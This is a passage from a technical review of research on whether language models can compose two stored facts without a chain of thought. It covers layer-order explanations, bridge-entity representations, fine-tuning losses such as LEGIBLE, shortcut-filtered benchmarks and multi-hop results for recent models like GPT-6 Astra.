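(L − 1) / 2L,

which is 48% for the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. The models should therefore have answered about half the questions if order were the only obstacle. Balesni and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because a model may store some facts more than once.

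The estimate depends heavily on how facts are stored, however. The table shows what the same reasoning gives for 32 layers under different assumptions.

| How the model stores each fact | Share of pairs in a usable order |
|---|---|
| In one random layer | 48% |
| In two random layers | 82% |
| Across eight consecutive layers, starting at random | 24% |
| Always in the same layer as every other fact | 0% |

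In the third row, the second lookup can start only after all eight layers of the first have run, which leaves far fewer usable pairs. The last row is extreme, but something like it could occur with fine-tuned facts. The models learned both kinds of fact from similar sentences at the same time, so training may well have changed much the same layers for both. In that case, layer order alone could explain results at chance. The arithmetic makes it less likely that layer order is the whole explanation, but only an experiment that controls which layers store the facts can test this properly.

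### Forcing the right order

Balesni and colleagues tried to control this by fine-tuning only some of the layers at a time:

1. They trained layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay", and froze the rest.
2. They trained layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, such as "Hay was born in Showing", and again froze the rest.
3. They trained all the layers on two-hop questions, with and without a chain of thought.

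They ran these stages twice, because a model that trains on one kind of data tends to forget what it learned from another. As a control, they ran the same stages with all layers trainable, which preserved most of the original performance.

The models still failed to answer the two-hop questions directly. This rules out the simplest version of the layer-order explanation, in which the model has a working lookup for each fact but the lookups are in the wrong order. It also counts against the idea that fine-tuning fails only because it puts all facts in the same layers.

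Staged training somewhat damaged the models' recall, and a model can't compose facts it has forgotten. But forgetting alone probably doesn't explain the result, since partial forgetting should lower accuracy without removing every sign of composition.

A more serious problem is that changing the weights in layers 0 to 12 doesn't ensure that the model finds Hay by layer 12, because the training rewards the model for producing "Hay" after the last layer. The lower layers could learn to change the state for Russ in a way that the frozen upper layers turn into "Hay" only near the end. The first fact would then be stored early but still become available too late for the second lookup.

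Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned facts become available late. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and examined the hidden state at the phrase that describes the bridge entity. Even at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, this state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before fine-tuning. This shows that a model can learn to state a fact without representing the new entity in its middle layers. However, Shi trained all layers, so the result may not apply to the forced-order experiment.

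### A fact in the right layers may still be unusable

The second stage has a similar weakness. The model learned "Hay was born in Showing" from sentences that contain the name "Hay", so layers 12 to 24 respond to the state that this name produces. The question about Russ's spouse doesn't contain the name. If the first lookup represents Hay differently, the model doesn't retrieve the second fact, even though it is stored in the right layers. Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this kind.

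Experiments with small models also suggest that storing the facts in the right layers isn't enough. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that when the second fact was unexposed, the lower layers still correctly represented the bridge entity. The upper layers had been trained on the single facts too, but they mostly learned to turn this representation into an output word instead of using it to look up the second fact. If Llama's upper layers did the same, they would turn the representation of Hay into the word "Hay" and never retrieve Showing.

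*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) tested the role of position in more detail. Its transformers learned every fact as a single-hop question, but their two-hop training questions left out particular parts of each hop. Without a chain of thought, the models could answer a new two-hop question only if each of its parts had appeared in the same position in other two-hop questions. This requirement is stricter than the one Ye and colleagues found, because their network eventually learned to use some unexposed facts in the first hop.

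*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how much information models of different sizes can store, and concludes that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer latent two-hop questions, but only once if it can write a chain of thought. This supports the two-copies argument. It also suggests that the model in the forced-order experiment lacked a copy of each fact that it could use for the second hop, because training layers 12 to 24 on single facts may have produced only another copy for stating the fact.

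The experiment therefore shows that imposing the correct order in this way isn't sufficient, but it leaves open whether the correct order is necessary.

### Training the model to find the bridge

Balesni and colleagues then tried to make the first lookup finish early. They added a second term to the training loss:

total loss = next-token loss + c × bridge loss,

where c sets the strength of the new term. It applied to the hidden state after layer 10 of Llama 3 8B, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. In the running example, this is the end of "Imagine" in "the singer of the song Imagine".

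The bridge loss had two versions. The first applied the logit lens to the hidden state and rewarded the model if the result predicted "John Lennon". The second rewarded the model for making the hidden state resemble the input vector for that name, the vector it would receive if the name were in the text. All the invented bridge names were single tokens, so neither version had to handle names of more than one token.

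Neither improved direct answers to the two-hop questions. But the bridge loss fell to zero on the training questions and stayed close to chance level on the test questions, so the models had apparently memorised the bridge entity for each training question rather than learned to find it in general. This experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a model found the right bridge early on a new question, because the models mostly didn't.

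A model that succeeded on this measure might still not use the bridge entity to find the answer. Balesni and colleagues note that their bridge loss rewards the model for representing John Lennon but not for looking up his spouse. They suggest that a better loss could also reward the bridge's influence on the final answer, although this would be hard to compute for large models.

### Facts in one document or one prompt

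Llama 3 8B did better than chance when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document, but its accuracy depended on the text between them. A few related details, such as the heights and hobbies of Russ and Hay, made little difference. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance when facts about three other chains came in between, and it dropped to chance with facts about ten, although the loss was still lower than for random answers.

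These results tell us little about layer order, because the model could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing.

The models' success when both facts are in the prompt isn't evidence about layer order either, and even this ability is fragile. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that large models tend to guess when the prompt contains distracting facts. A three-layer transformer they trained on the same kind of task also guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Their experiments on large models suggest that the small transformer's mechanism carries over, though only for facts in the prompt.

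*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models with 8 billion parameters barely learned two-hop reasoning over a prompt after training on a trillion tokens. The test consisted of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that another person was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last asked for a birth year. The best transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. We therefore can't assume that even fairly large models will succeed when the facts are in the prompt.

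### One invented fact and one real one

The most informative success in the revised paper comes from combining an invented first fact with a real second one. For example, the model learns during fine-tuning that the fictional Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works at a real bridge, and then has to name the city where she works. The bridge's location comes only from pretraining. No pretraining document could have linked her to the city, so a memorised answer can't explain the success.

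Balesni and colleagues reported an average accuracy of around 20%, with large differences between types of fact. Shi repeated the experiment with their 18 sets of 20 invented facts. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of the 1,380 two-hop questions correctly, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 11%. Both models often knew the second fact, since they answered 67% and 66% correctly when the question named the real entity. The two bridge losses didn't help much here either, and Llama scored between 16% and 22% with them.

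Layer order could explain why a real second fact helps. Biran and colleagues could read the final answer from a hidden state at the last word for 71% to 86% of the questions their models answered correctly. The answer became readable in the middle to upper layers, and they infer that these layers contain the information needed for the second hop. If so, pretraining may already have put many real facts where a second lookup can use them. But the model may store a fact in a different layer from the one where the answer becomes readable.

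The middle view predicts the same success for a different reason. Real facts are more likely than invented ones to have served as second hops in training, and Ye and colleagues found that this exposure can sometimes be enough for two-hop reasoning to work. Balesni and colleagues didn't test a real first fact with an invented second one, which would be a useful comparison.

They use the contrast between their experiments to warn about two kinds of mistake. One is a spurious success, where a model seems to compose real facts but has only learned a link from documents that mention them together. The other is a spurious failure, where a model fails because researchers taught it invented facts in an artificial way. In the first version of their paper, they came close to the second mistake by treating the failure on invented facts as a possible limit on latent reasoning in general.

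Balesni and colleagues' tests on real facts show why neither kind of evidence is enough. They gave 19 models questions from Biran and colleagues' collection and kept only those for which a model knew both single facts. Without a chain of thought, many models scored zero in most question categories but did better in others. Balesni and colleagues filtered out shortcuts the same way Biran and colleagues did, so the models may still have memorised some answers.

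### Evidence that order still matters

Shi provides more direct evidence that timing limits the second lookup in pretrained models. The experiment uses questions such as "Who is the head of state of the country of citizenship of Lena Hart?" Shi took the model's representation of the correct country from the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of the phrase describing the country. Each inserted representation came from the same layer as the one it replaced.

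Without the insertion, the models answered 3% to 6% of the questions correctly. Inserting the country in roughly layers 2 to 10 of Qwen 2.5 7B, or 6 to 12 of Qwen3 8B, raised this to between 20% and 26%. Naming the country in the question gave 22% to 34%. Inserting it in late layers didn't help, even though the model received the right entity each time, most likely because the second lookup could no longer start from a new entity by then.

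Knowledge editing provides similar evidence. AlphaEdit changes a fact by altering the MLPs in a model's early layers. In Shi's tests, the edited models correctly answered 46% to 53% of questions in which the edited fact was the first hop and an unedited fact was the second, but only 2% to 12% of those in which the edited fact was the second hop. The layer-order argument predicts this gap for facts stored in early layers. However, AlphaEdit also ties each edit to the subject's name, so second-hop edits may fail simply because the question doesn't contain that name.

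The results of ordinary fine-tuning don't necessarily contradict this, even though fine-tuned models were right 81% to 89% of the time when the changed fact came last in the chain. The answer to such a question is the phrase that fine-tuning taught the model to produce, and the models overused it. They kept only 26% to 42% of their correct answers about the same relation for other people, compared with at least 93% after AlphaEdit. A model that learns to say "Japan" whenever someone asks about citizenship can get these questions right without looking up the second fact.

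## Is the bridge entity stored in a form the second hop can use?

Even if a model finds the bridge entity early enough, the second hop may fail because the retrieved state differs from the one the entity's name would produce. Balesni and colleagues suspect this happened in their experiment. Researchers have tested this in both small and large models by swapping the bridge entity's hidden state, so results from the two sizes can be compared unusually closely.

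### How a small network comes to represent an entity

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* studies an eight-layer transformer much like the one Wang, Yue and colleagues trained, and the layer-5 state at "performer of" again showed the bridge entity. The researchers treated this state as the network's representation of the entity and tested whether it was the same for every fact that leads to that entity:

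1. They took a composed question from the training data, such as "Imagine, performer of, spouse of".
2. They ran the network on another single fact with the same bridge entity, such as "Jealous Guy, performer of", and saved the layer-5 state.
3. They put the saved state in place of the original one and checked whether the network still answered "Yoko Ono".

The state at "spouse of" also came from a question with a different answer, so a leftover trace of "Yoko Ono" couldn't explain a success. Replacing the bridge state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the network relied on that state.

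Early in training, the swap mostly failed. The network seemed to represent John Lennon differently for each fact that led to him. Swaps between exposed facts then began to work, at about the time the network learned to answer new combinations of exposed facts. Swaps that used a state from an unexposed fact began to work later, as the network learned to answer questions whose first fact was unexposed.

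The matching timing is less surprising than it looks because inserting the state from "Jealous Guy, performer of" is almost the same as prompting the network for the spouse of that song's performer, so the two success rates should rise together. The test is still useful because it shows that the state at this one position contains enough information for the second lookup.

The small network can eventually use an unexposed fact in the first hop because its upper layers learn from exposed facts how to get from John Lennon to his spouse. Once an unexposed fact produces the same representation of John Lennon, those layers can use it too. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, this did not happen when half or more of the facts were unexposed, perhaps because too few exposed facts then led to each entity.

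### Why an unexposed second fact still fails

When the network answers the single-hop question "John Lennon, spouse of", its lower layers find Yoko Ono by layer 5, so such questions train the upper layers only to turn that answer into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact.

Two tests support this explanation. For single facts, one linear function predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly from the layer-5 state, as we would expect if the upper layers only translate a finished answer. The prediction was much worse for two-hop questions. In the second test, blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on single facts, but blocking attention from the second relation to the first in the same layers reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero.

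Only composed training questions trained this network's upper layers to retrieve a fact from a hidden state that represents John Lennon, so the network failed whenever the second fact had not appeared in such a question.

### Two repairs to the small network

The more direct fix trains the upper layers to retrieve the unexposed facts. After 3.5 million steps of ordinary training, the researchers collected the layer-5 states that represent each entity and relation. They fed pairs of these states, such as those for John Lennon and "spouse of", directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the answer. They added no composed questions that used the unexposed facts. Accuracy on questions with an unexposed second fact rose substantially within 7,750 further steps.

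The other repair is weight sharing, which Wang, Yue and colleagues also used. The network runs the same four layers twice. The table shows the accuracy of these networks on new two-hop questions.

| Network and data | Both facts exposed | Only first unexposed | Only second unexposed | Both unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, artificial facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, artificial facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
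| GPT-style, Wikidata facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. For the network in the first row, an appendix gives accuracy of about 80% when only the first fact is unexposed and 60% when both are, with no explanation for the difference. The Wikidata results show that the repair works on real facts, but those networks were trained from scratch on an unusually dense set of facts, so the results don't show how the repair would affect a pretrained language model.

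Sharing weights also changed how the network represented the bridge entity. The cosine similarity between the layer-5 state for an entity found by lookup and the layer-1 state for the same entity when its name was in the input was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the one with shared weights. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With shared weights, the second run could therefore process a retrieved entity almost as if its name had been in the input.

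A further experiment suggests that both hops must use the same form for the bridge entity. The researchers kept separate weights but trained the upper four layers on the input vectors of every single fact. Accuracy reached nearly 100% when only the second fact was unexposed, but fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first fact was unexposed, so fixing the second hop had disrupted the first.

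### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, argue that many toy experiments don't teach the network that an entity is the same whether it appears as an output or an input, which large models learn in pretraining. In the toy data, "John Lennon" is an output in one fact and an input in another, and the network can fit both facts using unrelated features.

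They trained small networks on single facts only, so every two-hop question was unexposed. They then took the hidden state from "Imagine, performer of" and inserted it in place of "John Lennon" in "John Lennon, spouse of". The network failed to produce "Yoko Ono". As a remedy, they added training examples in which each bridge entity maps to itself:

John Lennon → John Lennon.

This is called an identity bridge. With it, several kinds of transformer answered almost all two-hop questions in the simplest task, which had one relation for each hop. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine, though stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the lost accuracy.

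The success in the simplest task doesn't seem to come from two lookups in sequence. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which every input token adds a fixed list of scores to the possible outputs:

score of "Yoko Ono" = score from "Imagine" + score from "performer of" + score from "spouse of".

With the identity bridge, John Lennon's list favours both "John Lennon" and "Yoko Ono", because the network has learned both as outputs for him. Imagine's list also has to favour "John Lennon". Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which similar lists share their structure, so Imagine's list starts to favour "Yoko Ono" too. "Spouse of" then raises the scores of all possible final answers, and "Yoko Ono" gets the highest score. Lin and colleagues prove that, in the simplest task, this network succeeds with the identity bridge and fails without it.

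The network takes a shortcut from the song to the spouse. It uses a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so it can't be finding Lennon first and his spouse second. The standard GPT-2 models had similar patterns of scores and lost accuracy at about the same rate on harder tasks, which suggests they used a similar shortcut. With stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights, the hidden states for "Imagine, performer of" did move closer to those for "John Lennon", so these networks may have learned something more like real composition.

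*Feature Resemblance* (2026) also proves that, in a stylised setting, identity examples are necessary for two-hop reasoning. They can't be necessary in general, because the networks with shared weights learned to compose unexposed facts without them.

The identity bridge probably doesn't explain much about large models. Lin and colleagues tested whether checkpoints of OLMo 2 could repeat a given token, and argue that pretraining teaches models to do this. If so, toy networks that lack this ability may lead us to underestimate large models. But a general ability to repeat text can't be sufficient for two-hop reasoning, because Balesni and colleagues found that pretrained models, which can surely repeat a name, still failed to compose two separately learned facts.

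Lin and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in pretrained models they had fine-tuned on single facts. They used prompts that leave out the first relation, such as one that says a novel "was born in the city of". The probability of the author's birthplace rose most for questions the model had learned to answer. They attribute this to a direct link from novel to city. However, a human reader would also take this odd phrase to mean the author's birthplace. The model may be filling in the missing relation and reaching the city through the author, so this test can't be used to distinguish a shortcut from composition.

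### How a large model reads the bridge

Shi asks a similar question about pretrained models in a recent single-author preprint, whose results need independent confirmation. The main test uses 213 two-hop questions where fine-tuning changed the first fact and the model already knew the second. For example, a model learns that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan and must then name her country's head of state. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could state the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions.

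In the preprint, Shi first identified the range of layers that use the bridge entity, called the reading window. The insertion experiment in the previous section showed that the second lookup must receive the entity by the early to middle layers. To find where the window ends, Shi blocked later words from attending to the phrase that describes the bridge, from different layers onwards. In Qwen 2.5 7B, blocking from layer 22 preserved 86% of the correct answers, and blocking from layer 24 preserved 99%. The model therefore seems to use the bridge phrase until about layer 24 of 28.

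Blocking this attention from the early layers onwards removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers across three models, so more than half didn't depend on this connection. In those cases, the models may have carried the bridge entity through other words or taken a shortcut.

Shi then repaired the bridge in the fine-tuned models by inserting the original model's state for the new country, again taken from the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. Accuracy reached 35–45% in Llama 3 8B and 45–51% in Qwen3 8B. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

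This is strong evidence that much of the failure comes from how the model represents the new first fact after fine-tuning. Shi's conclusion that the second hop is intact is slightly too strong. The same replacement gave 68% in Qwen 2.5 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably damaged something else as well.

### Training a fact in the form the model reads

Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

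total loss = next-token loss + 3 × (read loss + keep loss).

The read loss measures how far the bridge is from the model's own reading of the entity:

read loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the fine-tuned model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state for "Japan" in the neutral sentence. Both are taken at the layer where the reading window ends. The keep loss penalizes changes to the corresponding states for three other people, so that the model doesn't learn to treat everyone as a citizen of Japan. Training uses no two-hop questions.

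Accuracy on the 213 questions rose from 30% to 71% in Qwen 2.5, and to 62% and 63% in the other two models. The original models scored 54%, 51% and 52% on the same chains with the facts they had learned in pretraining. When Shi also rejected outputs that named the bridge entity or the old answer, Qwen 2.5 scored 50% with the new loss, 15% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35% with the facts from pretraining.

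The comparison with facts the model learned in pretraining isn't quite fair, because changing the first fact also changes which second fact the model needs. Japan's head of state may be easier to recall than that of Lena Hart's former country. Shi partly addressed this by training Qwen 2.5 again on first facts it had already learned. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 54% to 67% with the new loss but fell to 46% with ordinary fine-tuning. So pretraining may also leave some facts in a form that a second lookup can't easily use.

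The remedy also raised accuracy on Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real entities, from 17% to 49% in Llama 3 8B and from 11% to 41% in Qwen 2.5.

The choice of target matters more than the presence of an extra loss. When Shi changed only the target, training the bridge to resemble the input vector for "Japan" gave only 25% to 27% accuracy, and training it to resemble the output vector gave 22% or 23%. Balesni and colleagues used similar targets in their bridge losses, which may be another reason those losses didn't help.

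A target from a copying task, by contrast, worked fairly well. Shi took the model's state just before it repeated a name, and training the bridge to match that state gave between 49% and 67%. This could reconcile the identity bridge with the failures of large models. Pretraining may teach a model to connect an entity it reads with one it is about to output, but fine-tuning on a new fact doesn't make the bridge phrase produce that shared representation.

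Shi also compared 18 ways of training Qwen 2.5 on new facts, including several versions of the new loss. The model composed better when the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in more layers of the reading window (r = 0.95). Like the swaps in the small network, this correlation links successful composition to a consistent representation of the bridge entity. Extra training on reasoning questions about the new facts, by contrast, gave only 27% to 34%.

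### When both facts are new

Shi's main results concern one new fact followed by a known one. The preprint also reports 85% to 89% accuracy with LEGIBLE when both facts in the chain have changed. But these questions end in a changed fact, so the model could get them right by repeating the phrase it had just learned, without using the first fact.

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of composing two new facts. Dai, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 biomedical or academic facts at a time. For example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to name a drug that targets proteins expressed in the embryo. Before fine-tuning, the models knew at most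 6% of the single facts. Afterwards, they recalled at least 97% but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions correctly.

Even this modest success may overstate the models' ability to compose facts, because many proteins are expressed in the embryo and the scoring accepted any listed answer. The failure also extends beyond latent reasoning. When the three Qwen models wrote out their steps for the biomedical questions, they still answered only 13% to 39% correctly, although the scoring also rejected answers in the wrong format.

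Dai and colleagues applied back-patching to the source entity, here "embryo", but also allowed moves to later layers. Accuracy rose to between 18% and 54% when a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers worked. The most useful moves took a state from the early or late layers and put it into the middle ones. They conclude that the model has stored the new fact but doesn't make it available in the layers that carry out the second step.

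Some of these recoveries may be due to chance, as in Biran and colleagues' experiment. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted the state from an unrelated question, which raised accuracy in Qwen 2.5 3B from 11% to 18%. Inserting the question's own state raised it to 54%. But they inserted the unrelated state only into the layer it came from, which gave 36 attempts per question, while they moved the question's own state between any two layers, which gave 1,296. The control therefore underestimates how often at least one of 1,296 attempts would succeed by chance.

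Another test makes it less likely that the moved state contained the final answer. Dai and colleagues took the state from the single-hop question about the embryo, which mentions no drugs, and inserted it into the two-hop question. The same pairs of layers tended to work as before (r = 0.80).

They also turned the idea into a training method that makes the middle-layer state at the source entity resemble a later one. It raised two-hop accuracy from 9% to 17% in one Qwen model and from 10% to 19% in another, with smaller gains in two Llama models. They fixed the layers in advance, so these gains can't come from searching over layers. However, when Shi tested the method on questions with one new fact, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in all three models.

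### The four cases side by side

The table compares the small network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* with the results for large models. The categories match only approximately. The small network learned its unexposed facts alongside all the others, whereas the large models learned their new facts after pretraining. We also don't know how often the facts a large model already knew had appeared in composed sentences.

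| First fact | Second fact | Small network | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed or known | Exposed or known | Succeeds (about 100%) | Succeed about half the time (51% to 54%) |
| Unexposed or new | Exposed or known | Succeeds late in training (over 80%) | Weak after ordinary fine-tuning (11% to 30%), better with Shi's loss (41% to 71%) |
| Exposed or known | Unexposed or new | Fails | No clear test |
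| Unexposed or new | Unexposed or new | Fails | At chance in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, 5% to 18% in Dai and colleagues' |

The two kinds of model agree best in the last row, where both mostly fail. They agree less well in the second row than it might seem. On the questions about fictional people, Qwen 2.5 scored 11% after ordinary fine-tuning, barely above the 9% it scored before it had learned anything about them. Llama 3 improved more, from 8% to 17%, but the gain was still small. Large models can combine a new first fact with a known second one, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably teach them to.

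The third row would be the most informative, because the small network can't use a new second fact. Shi's fine-tuned models score high on questions that end in a changed fact, but this doesn't show that those models can use one, because they may have just repeated the new phrase. A fair test would teach a model many new second facts of the same kind, so that it couldn't guess which of the new answers to give.

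### Where the explanations differ

In the small network, the lower layers produce a good representation of the bridge entity, but the upper layers can't use it. Shi finds almost the opposite in large models, where the second lookup works fairly well when given a good representation, but fine-tuning doesn't produce one. The findings are compatible because they come from different rows of the table. The small network's lasting failure involves unexposed second facts, while Shi studied second facts that the model already knew.

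The closer parallel is with how the small network uses unexposed first facts. There, too, composition works only once a new fact produces the representation that the second lookup can already use. The small network needed a lot of training to reach that point, which suggests that Shi's models might also have improved with longer fine-tuning. But this is speculative, and He et al. found that small networks with shared weights could use new first facts almost immediately.

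The two kinds of model also seem to need different representations. In the small network with shared weights, composition worked when the bridge state resembled the state produced by the entity's name near the start of the network. In Shi's models, training the bridge to resemble the name's input vector didn't help. The difference makes sense because an ordinary language model doesn't send the bridge back through its first layers. The requirement that the two hops share a representation may therefore carry over, even if the specific representation doesn't.

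That principle may also apply to facts a model already knows. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes facts that support further inferences from facts that a model can only recall. Linear readability before fine-tuning was a better predictor of which facts would support inferences than recall was. The inferences were statistical, such as extending a new association from Paris to Munich, so this is only indirect evidence about two-hop questions. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) also emphasises prior learning, attributing successful generalisation to structures that exist before fine-tuning.

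The explanation drawn from the small network fits Dai and colleagues' results less well. Moving or reshaping the state at the source entity helped large models even when both facts were new, although they still got most of the questions wrong. It shouldn't have helped if large models could never use a second fact without practice in composed questions. Pretraining may give them a partly general ability to look up facts from hidden states, whereas the small network has to learn this separately for each fact.

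## Do recent models' successes contradict the small-model results?

Most of the pretrained models discussed so far are small or several years old. Some newer models answer many two-hop questions, and some questions with three or more hops, without a chain of thought. This appears to refute the prediction that models fail at direct composition.

After enough training, the small networks directly answered almost every new question that combined two exposed facts, but they kept failing when the second fact was unexposed. A large model's success contradicts this only if the model goes through the bridge entity and had no practice using the second fact as the second step. High scores on real facts rarely establish either condition.

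### A test that removes shortcuts

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* makes the most careful attempt to exclude shortcuts. It introduces SOCRATES, a dataset of 7,232 questions, and tests 41 models from 2024 or earlier on it.

Shortcuts are hard to avoid, as shown by their example question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson was also born in the United States, so a model could answer correctly without using her birth year. The researchers dropped questions in which the person and the event shared a country.

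They also dropped every question whose source and target appeared together, under any of their alternative names, in any of about 4.8 billion documents. These documents came from six public training collections, used as a proxy for most models' unpublished training data. The researchers also removed universities and people whose names gave away the country, such as the University of Washington. During testing, they excluded questions that a model could answer with the source removed, and replies that named the bridge before the answer.

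These precautions made a large difference. On a similar set of questions without them, the models' average score was about three times as high.

The table shows how often two of the best models answered correctly when they knew both single facts.

| Bridge | Share of questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 2% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 96% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
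| All types | 100% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because almost all the questions that passed the filters have a year as the bridge. If more of them had a country as the bridge, the same models would have scored much higher on latent reasoning. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall on the same measure, so it could usually combine two facts it knew once it wrote down the bridge.

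### Why countries worked and years didn't

Direct links between source and target probably don't explain the success with countries. The researchers checked the country questions again with Google Search and removed those whose source and target appeared together anywhere in the search results. In the five models with enough questions left, the score fell by only about 3% of its original value.

The researchers suggest that facts about countries appear in composed form more often in pretraining data, but they call this an untested hypothesis. The hypothesis fits the small-model results well. There are only about 200 countries, and writers often refer to them indirectly, such as by calling one the country where someone was born. Far fewer sentences refer to 1984 as the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth and then say who won a Nobel Prize that year. The model may have learned who won in 1984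 but had little training in retrieving the winner from a year that the text doesn't state.

A looser shortcut is also possible. A university's name might suggest something Korean without naming South Korea, and the model might associate Korean things with the South Korean anthem. The researchers tried to remove such names by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country, but a stronger model might pick up hints that these two missed.

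### Two and three hops at the start of 2026

Around the start of 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a test of newer models on facts they had learned in pretraining. In one question, the model has to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few documents are likely to connect Tesla with radon, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. It's also hard to guess, because nothing else in the question points to radon.

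Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. The bridge in the Tesla question is a number, like the years in SOCRATES, so the newer models' successes don't seem to be confined to questions whose bridge is a country. But the two tests use different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Greenblatt obtained these scores by adding filler after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. The models did worse without it. Repeating the question also helped.

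Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but unlike a chain of thought, it contains no intermediate answer and sends nothing back to an earlier layer, so it can't help a model that finds the bridge too late to look up the second fact. Repeating the question also lets the model process "spouse of" again after it has seen the song title. The failures that filler and repetition fixed were therefore probably not caused by facts stored in the wrong order.

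### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten questions. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of each model's 540 answers. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

The most useful examples lengthen one chain a step at a time. In the shortest version, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The next version replaces "Belgrade" with a description of it as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube. The third also replaces "the Danube" with the longest river through Ulm, and the longest version replaces "Ulm" with Albert Einstein's birthplace.

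| The chain starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |

From an informal test, Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Repeated attempts at one question show how reliably a model answers it, but they are weak evidence about other chains of the same length. Some answers are also easier to guess than they look. Most surnames have four to ten letters, which leaves only seven likely elements, so Sol's 30% on the shortest version may be partly luck. Subramani acknowledges that Astra may skip steps in some questions but thinks this unlikely for most of them.

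Broader tests also suggest a jump in what Astra can do without a chain of thought. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimated how long humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time without writing out any reasoning. The figure was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, the best model in their June 2026 study, and they expected it to reach about seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) already puts Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. But Astra did so well on many of the tasks that the researchers had to add ten imaginary, longer benchmarks and assume it would score zero on them. The tasks also include factual recall, mathematics and puzzles, so the estimate doesn't measure two-hop reasoning.

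One task in that suite, an "n-hop lookup" test with up to ten hops, comes closer. On 7 September 2026, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The name suggests that the prompt supplies the links. If so, the result shows that Astra follows links in a prompt far better than the 8-billion-parameter research models that could barely follow two, but it doesn't test whether Astra can combine facts stored in its weights.

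### Does Astra run its layers once?

Astra may not be a fair test of the small-model prediction, because it may not be an ordinary transformer. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, sending its hidden states through some layers more than once before it produces a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the original report as alarmist and said the company had limited how far the design goes.

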